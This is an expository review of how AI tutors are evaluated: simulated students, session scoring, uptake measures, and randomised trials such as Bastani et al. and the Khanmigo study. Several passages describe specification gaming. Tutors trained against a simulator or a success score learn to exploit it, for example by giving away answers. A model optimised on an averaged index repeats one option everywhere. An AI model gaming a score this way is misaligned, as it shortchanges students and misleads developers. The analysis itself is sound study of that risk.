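At the second test, however, the student still had access to the whole dialogue, so the test measured something closer to what Soderstrom and Bjork call performance than to learning. Macina and colleagues used a stricter test in their leakage experiments, removing the tutor's messages and changing the problem. But the student's own messages can still contain notes from the lesson, which a child could not consult in an exam.

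### How closely they match real students

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulators directly with real children. They used online chats between middle-school students and human tutors on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Each simulator read a real lesson up to a student's turn and wrote what it thought the student would say. The researchers then checked whether the real and simulated turns made the same kind of move (for example, answering or asking for help), whether both were right or both were wrong, and, where the real student had made an error, whether the simulator had made the same one. The table gives the matches as percentages:

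| Simulator | Same kind of move | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 50 | 59 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1, personality profile | 53 | 60 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 58 | 59 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real lessons | 68 | 58 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of this student's lesson | 51 | 68 | 18.7 |

The last simulator was given a summary of how the real student behaved in the lesson it was meant to reproduce, but it still missed the student's error about four times out of five. Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics rated a sample of turns from three of the simulators, and their ratings showed much the same pattern.

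The prompted models look better in the middle column because most of the real students' answers were right and the prompted models nearly always answered correctly. They failed to imitate the gaps in a student's knowledge. In a tutoring test, a simulated student like this appears to learn very easily, since it gives the right answer after almost any hint. Adak and colleagues list several ways in which simulators go wrong, including fake confusion, leaked competence and unrealistic learning, and point out that each makes the tutor look better than it is.

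The prompted students were also too polite and too wordy. When a tutor offered to leave a student to enter her answer, the real student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Real students averaged 4.1 words a turn, but GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9, even with an example lesson to imitate. GPT-4.1 also asked for information more often than real students did and went off topic less. The fine-tuned model was too terse, averaging 2.3 words a turn. It also wrote in much the same way for every student, although some real students were chatty and others consistently sounded helpless.

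One reason for these misses is that the simulators had no information about the student's past. In *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) added this information, using 1,775 tutoring dialogues and 66,705 answers from 670 students. They trained one model to turn a student's last eight answers and three dialogues into a profile of the student's knowledge, misconceptions and way of talking. A second model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, used the profile to play the student.

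With the student's history, the fine-tuned model made the same kind of move as the real student 64% of the time and the same error 15% of the time. Without it, the figures were 59% and 10%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, scored lower even with the history in its prompt, at 50% and 9%. The history therefore helps only a little, and using a more capable model doesn't seem to solve the problem.

The 15% figure measures how well a simulator predicts one student's next mistake, which is harder than anything an evaluator needs. To compare tutors, simulated students only need, as a group, to make the same errors as real students, at the same rates. Suppose that 40% of real students get a question wrong, and that they make four different errors equally often. A simulator that reproduced these rates perfectly would match a particular student's error only 10% of the time (0.4 × 0.25). The findings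 about groups are therefore more serious, such as the surplus of right answers, the length of replies and the shortage of students who go off topic.

Both studies also restarted from the real conversation at every turn, so a simulator's mistakes never accumulated. They do accumulate in a fully simulated lesson, where a student who solves the second step too easily changes the conversation the tutor responds to at the third.

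### Reactions to different tutors

Adak and colleagues distinguish three things that a simulator might get right. Its errors and requests for help might resemble those of real students, its level of ability might be accurate, and it might respond to different tutor moves as real students do. They call the last interventional fidelity. It matters most for comparing tutors, but tests like those above can't establish it, because a transcript only shows how a student responded to the reply she received, and nobody knows how she would have responded to a different one.

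Testing it would take an experiment. Researchers could find real students who write 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, send reply A to a random half and reply B to the rest, and then give everyone a new sum to do alone. They would put the simulated students through the same procedure. Random assignment is essential, because tutors tend to explain more to students who are struggling, and ordinary transcripts would make explanations look harmful. The results might look like these invented ones:

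| | Correct after A | Correct after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 35% | 45% | +10 |
| Simulator 1 | 65% | 76% | +11 |
| Simulator 2 | 42% | 38% | −4 |

Simulator 1 is the better one for choosing a tutor because it picks the right reply, even though it is much too good at fractions. Simulator 2 has the same average score as the real students, 40%, and might pass for one in conversation, but it picks the wrong reply.

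The experiment would need nearly 400 real students for each reply to detect a ten-point difference reliably. It would also validate the simulator only for this kind of error and these kinds of help. A simulator that works well for fractions could still be useless for essays, or for tutors that rely on long chains of questions.

### Screening tutors with an imperfect student

Simulated students can reveal a tutor's faults even when they are unrealistic. If a tutor tells a simulated student that the wrong answer 2/5 is right, it will probably tell some children the same thing. In SIT-Eval, GPT-5 with the longer prompt sent an empty message in 265 of 650 turns, a fault that can be found without a realistic student. Simulated students are also mostly attentive, cooperative and quick to get the answer. A tutor that can't teach them is therefore unlikely to do better with bored children, but success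 with them is much weaker evidence of how well it would teach real students.

Even a modest correlation between simulated and real results would help developers choose what to try next. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a tutor, and their scores with simulated students correlate at 0.4 with how much real students would learn from them. On average, the best of 20 scores is about 1.87 SD above the mean. The top-scoring version would therefore be about 0.75 SD (0.4 × 1.87) better than the average version at teaching real students, where the SD is that of real teaching results across the 20 versions. If the correlation were zero, the developer would only have wasted some computing time, but if it were negative, because the simulator rewards telling and real students don't benefit from it, the developer would tend to discard the best versions.

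Screening tutors with simulated students will also reject some good tutors. A tutor that spends its first few messages getting an anxious student to talk will gain nothing from them if the simulated student isn't anxious. A tutor that tests a child's patience may pass easily, because a simulated student doesn't leave.

Training a tutor against a simulator is riskier than using the simulator to choose between finished versions of the tutor. Over thousands of lessons, the tutor can learn to do whatever makes that particular model produce a right answer, whether or not it would help a child. Developers can guard against this by testing the tutor on a different simulator from the one they used in training. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with a tutor built from the Jamie dialogues. They tested it on GPT-4o, which played an engaged student, one with little prior knowledge and one who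 had lost interest, and the tutor did well with all three. But two language models can be unrealistic in the same ways, so Scarlatos and colleagues recommend that developers also run controlled comparisons with real students before deploying a tutor widely.

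## Scoring whole sessions and what students do next

Suppose the fractions student gets five sums wrong in the same way, and the tutor answers each one with a question like reply B, such as "Is 2/9 larger or smaller than 1/4?" Each reply fits the mistake, withholds the answer and gives her something to do, so a rater reading them one at a time could give all five high marks. But together they make a poor lesson, because a good tutor would notice after the second or third sum that she keeps adding the denominators, and would show her how to find a common denominator.

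The same five questions would also be a poor lesson for an improving student. Once she has started to compare her answers with 1/2 or 1/4 by herself, a tutor who keeps asking her to do it takes away her chance to remember to do it. The order of the tutor's moves matters too, since a worked example helps more before she tries a similar sum than after she has solved three.

### Why an average favours repetition

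Suppose a tutor makes n moves, a₁ to aₙ, for a student described by x, and s(a, x) is the score for how well a move suits that student. The simplest score for the whole sequence is the average:

score = [s(a₁, x) + s(a₂, x) + … + s(aₙ, x)] / n

The student is the same in every term, and no term compares one move with another. The same move therefore scores highest in every term, and the best sequence is that move repeated n times. If two moves score 0.6 and 0.5, using the first five times scores 0.60. Using it three times and the second twice scores (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.56, even if every teacher would prefer the mixture. Better estimates of the two values wouldn't change this, because variety lowers the score unless the moves are exactly tied.

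The result is different if the student changes. Say that after three activities she has learned the basics, so the first option is now worth only 0.3 and the second 0.7. Repeating the first option scores 0.48, while switching after the third activity scores 0.64. But the evaluator has to know how she has changed, which depends partly on what the tutor did.

Turn-level ratings of real conversations avoid some of this problem, because raters read the student's latest message before they score the reply, but fixed labels bring it back. On MRBench's rubric, a tutor who says "try the next one on your own" would probably lose the mark for guidance, while one who gave a good hint every time would keep it, even if they never reduced the help. In EduFair-Bench, Zhao and colleagues average the labels for a tutor's replies over each dialogue. Their only measures of the whole conversation are simple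 counts, such as the number of tutor turns and the average number of words per turn.

### Training a tutor on an average

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tested what happens when a developer trains a tutor to maximise a score of this kind. Their score, the adaptivity index, rates lesson plans. A tutor reads an 80- to 120-word description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it picks one of four options for each of five features: the complexity of the content, the kind of thinking required, the amount of support, how the student engages with the material, and how the lesson approaches the subject. Tables based on learning theory give each option a value from −1 to +1 for each relevant condition, such as whether the learner is a novice. The index is the average over all 25 choices.

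For example, these are the values for support when a novice is learning in a guided setting:

| Support | Value for a novice | Value in a guided setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive guidance | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Complementary support | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Facilitative coaching | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Autonomy-supportive | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

A plan with complementary support in all five activities scores 0.75 for support. A plan with complementary support in the first three activities, coaching in the fourth and student autonomy in the fifth scores (3 × 0.75 + 0 − 0.75)/5 = 0.30. The second plan gradually withdraws help, as scaffolding theory recommends, but scores less than half as much.

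Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote plans for 2,000 such learners and averaged 0.29 on the index. Choosing options at random would score about 0.18. The researchers then took the 30 lowest-scoring plans and tried to correct them. They couldn't retrain Gemini, whose weights are private, so they used an open model, Qwen3-32B, as a stand-in. They trained it on the choices that maximised the index in 589 cases, including those 30.

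Thirty-one educators rated the plans from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the learner. All had education degrees and were taking a graduate programme in AI and education. They rated Gemini's original plans first, and the retrained model's plans for the same 30 learners several weeks later. They didn't know about the index or which plans had changed. As a control, eight of Gemini's highest-scoring plans stayed the same in both rounds.

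| Plans | Index, first round | Index, second round | Rating, first round | Rating, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lowest-scoring, replaced | 0.05 | 0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 highest-scoring, unchanged | 0.59 | 0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The index rose sharply for the replaced plans, but their ratings fell by almost a point and a half, with declines in overall fit and all five kinds of choice. In every plan, the retrained model picked one option for each kind of choice and repeated it in all five activities. It did the same for 200 learners who weren't in the training data. Two people coded a sample of the educators' comments on each plan's weakest aspect. They found complaints about repetition in 19–25% of comments on the retrained model's plans and in at most 3% of comments on the originals.

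The retrained model had also stopped adapting its choice of thinking task to the learner, and gave all 200 new learners repeated practice, whatever they already knew. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four choices still raised the overall index from 0.30 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at the overall index would have thought the tutor had become more adaptive.

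### How much the experiment shows

The control plans make it unlikely that the educators became stricter between rounds. The change of model doesn't explain the rise in the index, because Qwen scored 0.06 on the 30 cases before retraining, almost the same as Gemini, and none of its plans repeated one option throughout. But no educator rated Qwen's plans from before retraining, so the fall in ratings could partly reflect a difference between the two models that the index doesn't measure.

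A bigger problem is the description that accompanied each choice. The training examples used a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the retrained model copied them word for word in 748 of its 750 descriptions for the 30 cases. Gemini's descriptions were longer and referred to the learner's situation. The educators saw these descriptions, so they may have marked the new plans down for being generic as well as repetitive. Even those who didn't mention repetition gave the new plans an average of only 3.2, well below the original 4.46. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two causes. Pairing the same choices with descriptions written for each learner would help separate them.

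The model's repetition is also unsurprising, since every plan it learned from repeated itself. The experiment shows what a perfect score on this index looks like, and that educators dislike it. A tutor trained by trial and error might not reach a perfect score.

The researchers conclude that a valid measure can still be a bad training target. That is true in general, but it isn't clear that the index was a valid measure of what these educators value. In the first round, the educators rated the 30 worst plans about as highly as the eight best, possibly because 90% of their ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little variation for any measure to predict. The arithmetic of repetition doesn't depend on whether the index was valid.

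The experiment also measured opinions about lesson plans rather than learning, since no student followed any of the plans. Five rounds of practice may work well for some students even if the plan looks dull on paper, and students may learn nothing from a varied plan that teachers like.

Allowing for the learner's progress didn't fix the index. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz rescored the plans, assuming that the learner moved up a stage every two activities and had a sound basic knowledge by the third. This cut the retrained model's lead from 0.37 to 0.07. Faster and slower schedules gave results between −0.02 and 0.15, so the index didn't clearly rate the educators' preferred plans as better under any schedule.

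Simple precautions work better. One is to publish an example of a perfect answer so that teachers can see whether it is absurd. Another is to report how often a tutor repeats itself alongside its score. Developers can also change one fact about the learner to see whether the tutor's choices change, and check that the description contains the facts used for scoring. In this study, neither model could reliably tell the learner's stage from the description, and a simple text classifier did no better, so the tutor lost marks for not using information it hadn't been given.

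### Criteria for a whole session

An alternative to scoring single replies is to score the session as a whole. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of safety in tutoring, has separate criteria for single replies and for conversations. The conversation criteria cover whether the student's misconception shrinks over the turns, her understanding deepens and the tutor sustains her motivation. The 25-item rubric in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* includes whether the tutor communicates a clear plan and avoids contradicting its earlier statements.

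Three criteria deal most directly with how a session develops. Each can be satisfied by a tutor that isn't teaching well:

| Criterion | What a rater looks for | How a poor tutor could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | Later tasks ask for more than earlier ones | Setting harder sums whether or not she is ready |
| Fading | The tutor helps less as she succeeds more | Helping less on a fixed schedule |
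| Closure | She ends by solving or explaining something alone | Asking for a summary, which she copies from the tutor |

An evaluator could measure fading with the five-level scale that Lee and Park use for help, which runs from 0 (almost none) to 4 (a complete solution). Help levels of 4, 3, 1 and 0 on four similar sums look like fading, but a tutor that had lost patience would produce the same numbers. It would be more informative to compare how the tutor responds to success and to failure:

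responsiveness = average change in help after a failed attempt − average change in help after a successful one

If help goes up by one level after failures and down by one after successes, the score is 2. A tutor that follows a fixed schedule regardless of the student's results would score about 0. The measure only works if the session contains several comparable sums, which rules out most benchmark dialogues. The labels would also contain errors. Lee and Park's automatic classifier agreed with human labels 75% of the time, and most of its errors came from confusing explanations with complete solutions.

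Other measures only require counting. *TeachLM* (2025), a study of tutors trained on real lessons, uses the student's share of all the words, the average length of the tutor's messages, and the number of turns before the tutor ends the discussion. These measures show when a tutor lectures or gives up early, but not whether a student writes a lot because she is explaining or because she is confused.

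*Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) tries to measure progress by comparing the meaning of each tutor message with that of the student's next one. A program converts each message into a list of numbers, and the exchange counts as progress if the cosine similarity of the two lists (1 means the same direction) is below 0.70. This rule also counts off-topic replies as progress. The paper acknowledges that novelty doesn't guarantee good scaffolding, and reports the measure alongside answer leakage and whether the student reached the main idea.

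For *StudentBench*, Northcutt and colleagues check whether each of six teaching elements, such as giving the student a chance to attempt a problem before showing the solution, occurs at least once in a session. A tutor gets no extra credit for repeating an element, but they point out that longer sessions have an advantage. Longer dialogues similarly tend to have higher leak rates.

### What session scores cost

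Whole sessions take longer to read and produce fewer scores. A hundred sessions of 20 replies each provide 2,000 turn-level ratings but only 100 conversation-level ratings. Less than a twentyfold amount of information is lost, because replies in the same session tend to be similar, but an evaluator will still usually need more sessions to tell two tutors apart.

A score for a whole session is also harder to use, because a low score for closure could come from the last reply or from a misunderstanding ten turns earlier. Adak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in training tutors. Scores for every reply are easier for the tutor to learn from but also easier to exploit, while outcomes at the end of the session reflect student learning more closely but are noisy.

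Raters may not judge the session separately from its replies either. In Magee's study, the language model's whole-session scores correlated at 0.907 with its scores for individual turns. Claude, which ran the study, concluded that most of the session score was redundant and cut its six dimensions to three: the shape of the lesson, adaptation over time, and closure. That may be right for those conversations, which had only three to five turns and a simulated student, but a halo effect may also explain the correlation. A good test would be to shuffle a lesson's problems, or restore help that the tutor had gradually withdrawn, and see whether the session score drops.

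### Following the student's next move

A session score still mostly describes what the tutor did, whereas uptake is whether and how the student uses a reply. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured uptake in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor sent feedback, and the student could revise the program and resubmit it. The researchers analysed 10,235 submissions.

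For each sentence of feedback, GPT-4.1 compared the programs before and after and judged whether the sentence had influenced the student's changes. If it had, the model also judged whether the student had applied it correctly. This gives two scores for each message:

relevance = sentences the student used / all sentences in the message

success = sentences applied correctly / sentences the student used

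If a student uses three out of four sentences and applies two of those three correctly, relevance is 75% and success is 67%. Two people checked 20 examples, which is a small sample. GPT-4.1's agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was 0.67 to 0.76 for relevance and 0.80 to 1.00 for success.

Niousha and colleagues compared two tutors, both based on GPT-4. The one used in autumn 2025 first looked for likely misconceptions in a list written by instructors, and the one used in autumn 2024 didn't. On MRBench's rubric, both did so well that there was little room between them. The newer tutor identified the mistake in 98% of its messages, compared with 94% for the older one, and withheld the answer in nearly 100%, compared with 94%. Scores for guidance and for making the next step clear were almost the same. The uptake scores, given here as average percentages, differed more:

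| Assignment | Relevance, 2024 tutor | Relevance, 2025 tutor | Success, 2024 tutor | Success, 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 83 | 26 | 56 |
| 2 | 72 | 81 | 33 | 52 |
| 3 | 67 | 82 | 49 | 52 |
| 4 | 74 | 86 | 60 | 56 |
| 5 | 64 | 85 | 48 | 53 |

Students used more of the newer tutor's advice on every assignment. They were also much better at applying it on the first two, but not on the last three. On the fourth, students with the older tutor did slightly better.

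The tutors may not have caused these differences. The two groups took the course a year apart, and the later students may have been better prepared or more used to working with AI. The researchers plan to assign tutors at random within a single semester, which would solve this problem. The relevance score can also overstate the tutor's effect, because students saw which tests their program had failed and could have made the same correction without reading the feedback.

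Within each semester, students were generally more likely to use feedback that met the rubric's criteria, but they were about equally likely to apply it correctly whether it met them or not. The exception was feedback that revealed the answer. With the older tutor, the success score was 68% for messages that revealed the answer and 51% for those that didn't. With the newer one, the scores were 79% and 53%. Niousha and colleagues suggest that students were copying. A tutor trained only to raise the success score would soon start giving away answers.

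They also argue that uptake is more closely associated than the rubric with whether students find feedback helpful. Students had rated the feedback on about 38% of submissions. Both uptake scores were clearly associated with a good rating, while guidance was the only rubric dimension with a clear positive association. But the two sets of measures explained the ratings almost equally badly. The rubric model had a pseudo-R² of 0.0048 and the uptake model 0.0047, where 0 means no improvement over a model with no predictors. Using both sets gave 0.0064. This is weak support for preferring uptake, though it suggests that the two measure somewhat different things.

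### Students in benchmarks and students in real chats

Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, define uptake differently, as how far the student follows the tutor's lead. A student who answers the tutor's question gets a high score, and one who ignores it and asks for the solution gets a low one. GPT-5-mini scored each turn for both scaffolding and uptake in more than 9,000 chats from nine collections. The table gives the average for each collection:

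| Collection | Tutor | Students | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human | Simulated | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | Human | Mixed | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | Human | Real, school | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | AI | Simulated | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA | AI tutor | Real, school | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U | AI tutor | Real, university | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | AI tutor | Real, university | 2.86 | 0.30 |
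| StudyChat | General AI assistant | Real, university | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | AI assistant for course materials | Real, university | 1.41 | −0.07 |

Researchers build and test tutors on collections like the first four, in which students nearly always go along with the tutor. In most of the real deployments, students were much more likely to steer the conversation themselves. Developers who test only on cooperative dialogues may therefore never find out what their tutor does when a student ignores its question.

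The reason for the gap is less clear. The students in QATD2k were real schoolchildren, and their uptake was as high as that of the simulated students, but their tutors were human. The four collections with the lowest uptake come from universities. CoMTA, in which real schoolchildren used an AI tutor on Khan Academy, had fairly high uptake, but it is a selection of good examples. The students' age, the kind of tutor and who started the conversation could all contribute. In the last two collections, the assistants also offered little scaffolding, so the students had little to follow.

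More scaffolding didn't reliably go with more uptake. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero across the benchmark chats, perhaps because uptake hardly varied there. It was 0.35 for the real AI tutors and 0.31 for the assistants. Neagu and colleagues call the link negligible, which seems too strong for the last two correlations, but they are right that most of the variation in uptake must have other causes. Their measure of uptake also needs more validation. Two people who reviewed 282 chats agreed with about 79% of the judge's scores, but they saw each score before deciding, which makes agreement more likely.

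They don't consider low uptake a failure in itself. A student can ignore an AI tutor's question without seeming rude, and may have good reasons to. She might have been stuck for hours and need an explanation, or have thought of a better question than the tutor's. If the fractions student responds to reply B with "do the bottoms have to match first?", she has found the idea she was missing without answering the tutor's question.

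### Why uptake is not learning

Uptake shows whether a reply had any visible effect on the student, which ratings of the reply can't do. If students consistently ignore a hint that experts rate highly, the hint probably needs to change. Uptake data also come from real use at almost no extra cost, and researchers can connect them to particular features of replies. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students who had said they were confused showed more understanding in their next message after replies with concrete examples or comparisons, and less after long replies. The length result could be misleading, though, since a tutor may write more when a student is more confused.

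Uptake also depends on how feedback is presented, not just on the reply itself. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting AI feedback to 13,037 university students. When students only received comments, the estimated chance that they would use them was 14.1%. When the AI was available but students had to start the conversation, it was 0.1%. When the system asked them to choose suggestions, judge their relevance and discuss them with the AI, it was 26.2%. The groups were successive cohorts, so other things may have changed between them, but differences this large make it risky to compare uptake across products with different interfaces. Uptake scores also leave out students who never open the tutor, and low use has been a problem for Khanmigo.

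Even when students use a reply, they may not learn from it. If the fractions student reads reply A and writes "5/6", she has applied the tutor's advice correctly. If she reads reply B, thinks for a minute and writes "smaller?? but I did it right", she has answered the question but hasn't corrected her work. The first response would get the higher success score, though she may be closer to understanding her mistake in the second case.

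Lee and Park compared the StudyChat conversations with real exam scores. How much help the assistant gave was related to what students did next. After an explanation, students most often asked a question about a concept (41% of the time), and after a complete solution, they most often asked the assistant to write something else (30%). The pattern held among students who had made similar kinds of request. But the average level of help barely improved predictions of scores on three later exams, which students took without AI. Prior results and the kinds of messages students sent explained 12–30% of the variation in scores. Adding the level of help explained only one or two percentage points more, and none of the three increases was statistically significant.

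This result shows that a feature of a tutor's replies can be clearly related to the student's next message and still be a poor predictor of how she does in an exam. The study can't rule out that the level of help makes a difference, because the assistant gave hardly any hints to compare with its explanations and solutions, and the help wasn't assigned at random.

The student's next attempt at a different problem is a better sign of learning than her next message. If she tries 2/3 + 1/4 and writes 11/12 before the tutor says anything, she can't have copied the answer from the earlier reply. But she may still be following the method from that reply, which she used a minute ago and can still see on her screen.

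## Trials that measure learning in real students

An unaided test can show whether a student has learned to add fractions, but not whether she learned it from the tutor. To find that out, researchers can run a randomised trial, in which they assign some students to the tutor by chance and the rest to something else. If the groups are large enough and one does better later, the tutor is probably the reason.

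### Choices that decide what a trial measures

The comparison group can use a textbook, ordinary lessons, a human tutor, or the same software with the AI switched off. If students with an AI tutor do better than students with a textbook, the cause may be the tutor's teaching, but it may also be extra practice, instant marking or the novelty of a laptop. A school deciding whether to buy the product may not need to know which of these caused the improvement. A developer who wants to know whether students learn from the conversation itself needs a comparison group that gets everything except the conversation.

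*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school students practised mathematics on the same software, with or without AI help, and took a test a week later. During practice, students with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered those they reached more accurately. The higher accuracy may partly reflect differences between the students who reached a given question in each group. The delayed test avoids this problem if every student takes it.

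A test given right after practice may mostly measure performance rather than learning, but a delayed test misses students who drop out before it. An effect is likely to look larger the sooner the test is given and the more its questions resemble the practice problems.

Researchers also have to decide whether to randomise individual students or whole classes. Randomising individuals gives a more precise result for the same number of students, but a student with the tutor can pass its hints to a classmate without it, and a teacher may change the lesson for everyone. Randomising whole classes limits these effects but requires many more students.

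### Practice scores and exam scores in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial of two GPT-4 tutors with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned each of about 50 classes to one of three groups. One group used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, with a prompt telling the model to act as a tutor. Another used GPT Tutor, whose prompt also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told the model to give hints but not the answer. The control group had only books and notes.

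Each class had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with whatever help their group had, and then everyone took a closed-book exam without a computer. Each exam problem resembled one of the practice problems. The table gives average scores as percentages. For the two AI groups, each average is the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Group | Practice | Exam |
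|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Tutor raised practice scores by about 1.26 SD, but its students did about as well as the control group on the exam. Students who used GPT Base did better than the control group in practice but about 0.19 SD worse on the exam, a difference that news reports usually quote as a 17% fall.

Students noticed little of this. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT Base students didn't think they had done worse or learned less, and that GPT Tutor students thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

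One likely reason for the harm is answer leakage, since the most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base also gave a correct answer only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether exam scores suffered more on problems where it made more errors. They found no clear pattern for logic errors and a weak one for arithmetic errors, so they mainly blame students' reliance on GPT Base. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but students could still copy its answers.

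The trial can't show which safeguard helped, because GPT Tutor was both given the solutions and made to withhold them from students. It also doesn't rule out an effect of GPT Tutor on learning. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the exam runs from about −0.11 to +0.08 SD, which includes benefits large enough to matter to a school. Students took each exam at the end of the same session, so the trial didn't measure whether the harm from GPT Base lasted.

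### AI tutors against human teaching

In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested an AI tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course for life scientists. They wrote instructions for the tutor to follow in each lesson. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that students learned up to twice as much with the tutor as in an active-learning class, where a human instructor taught them as a group.

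*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial in which students took one of two lessons in class and the other with an AI tutor, in random order. Comparing each student's results across the two formats removes much of the noise from differences in ability. The class was well designed, which made it a demanding comparison for the tutor.

However, students took the test immediately after the lesson, and two lessons are too few to show what happens once the novelty wears off. "Twice the gain" also doesn't show how big the gain was, since two extra correct answers are twice as many as one whether the test has five questions or fifty. And a tutor that physics teachers have prepared lesson by lesson is very different from a general assistant with a one-line prompt.

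*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which Google and Eedi compared an AI tutor, LearnLM, with human tutors in five UK secondary schools. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi's mathematics platform over seven weeks. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The trial randomly assigned 91 students to always receive a written hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. The platform then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, so the same student might talk to both. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it.

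The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three points after the help, adjusted for students' earlier performance:

| Help | Same question again | At least one question in the rest of the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4 | 86.8 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 94.9 | 60.7 |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0 | 95.4 | 66.2 |

Human tutors beat written hints by 26 points when students retried the question they had just discussed, but by only 4.5 points on the next unit. LearnLM's advantage over hints fell from 28 points to 10. Some drop is expected because the next unit covers a new topic, but measuring only the retry would have greatly overestimated how much tutoring helps with later work.

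LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit was the result that attracted the most attention. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Google and Eedi estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, which is promising but leaves a reasonable chance that it wasn't. Students may also have started the next unit only minutes later, so the result measures transfer more than retention.

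The trial tested LearnLM under the supervision of 17 tutors, who approved about three-quarters of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44% of edits, or about one draft in nine), because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. Without a supervisor, students would have received those messages, and some might have stopped trying. The human tutors also said they learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own chats, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

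### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in ordinary schools over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Students in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, were already attending daily remedial mathematics sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in those sessions. Khanmigo asked guiding questions and didn't give answers. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included at least some practice software without conversational AI.

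The outcome was the district's regular mathematics test, which the researchers didn't design around the tutor. Scores rose by about 0.06 SD more per school year in the grades with Khanmigo than in the grades without it. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, though the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. The overall estimate of 0.06 is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.035 and a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.13.

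Most or all of this gain may have come from practice. Students with Khanmigo spent about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy and gained an estimated 0.0072 SD per hour. In an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, the estimated gain per hour was 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the achievement data can be explained without any effect from the AI tutor.

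That reading is fair, but it compares two studies, and the earlier one wasn't randomised. The standard error on the new estimate is 0.0040, so an hour with Khanmigo available could be worth nothing or twice the average for an hour without it. The researchers also randomised access to an AI tutor in a one-class experiment in the same district. Access improved students' accuracy on the next question, but the effect on a test a week later was small and imprecisely estimated.

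### How low use hides a benefit

Students made little use of Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% sent it at least one message, but the median student used it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of all messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but the share of sessions with a student message didn't detectably change.

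If students who don't use a tutor get no benefit from it, then

measured effect = share of students who use it × average effect on those who do

If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.3 SD but only one in five students offered it uses it, the average effect across all those students will be 0.06 SD. Researchers still have to include everyone who was offered the tutor, because the students who choose to use it are often more motivated, and comparing only them with the whole control group would attribute the effect of their motivation to the tutor.

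Researchers can instead divide the measured effect by the share of students who took part. Many Tennessee students left the remedial sessions as their scores improved, and in the second year about 61% of the sample was attending at any one time. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a full year in the programme. This assumes that students gain nothing after they leave, so the estimate is too high if they keep some benefit.

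In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, favours the 0.14 figure and points out that his organisation didn't design or run the study. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what the whole programme does for students who attend. It doesn't show what Khanmigo does for students who talk to it, because "taking part" here means attending the sessions.

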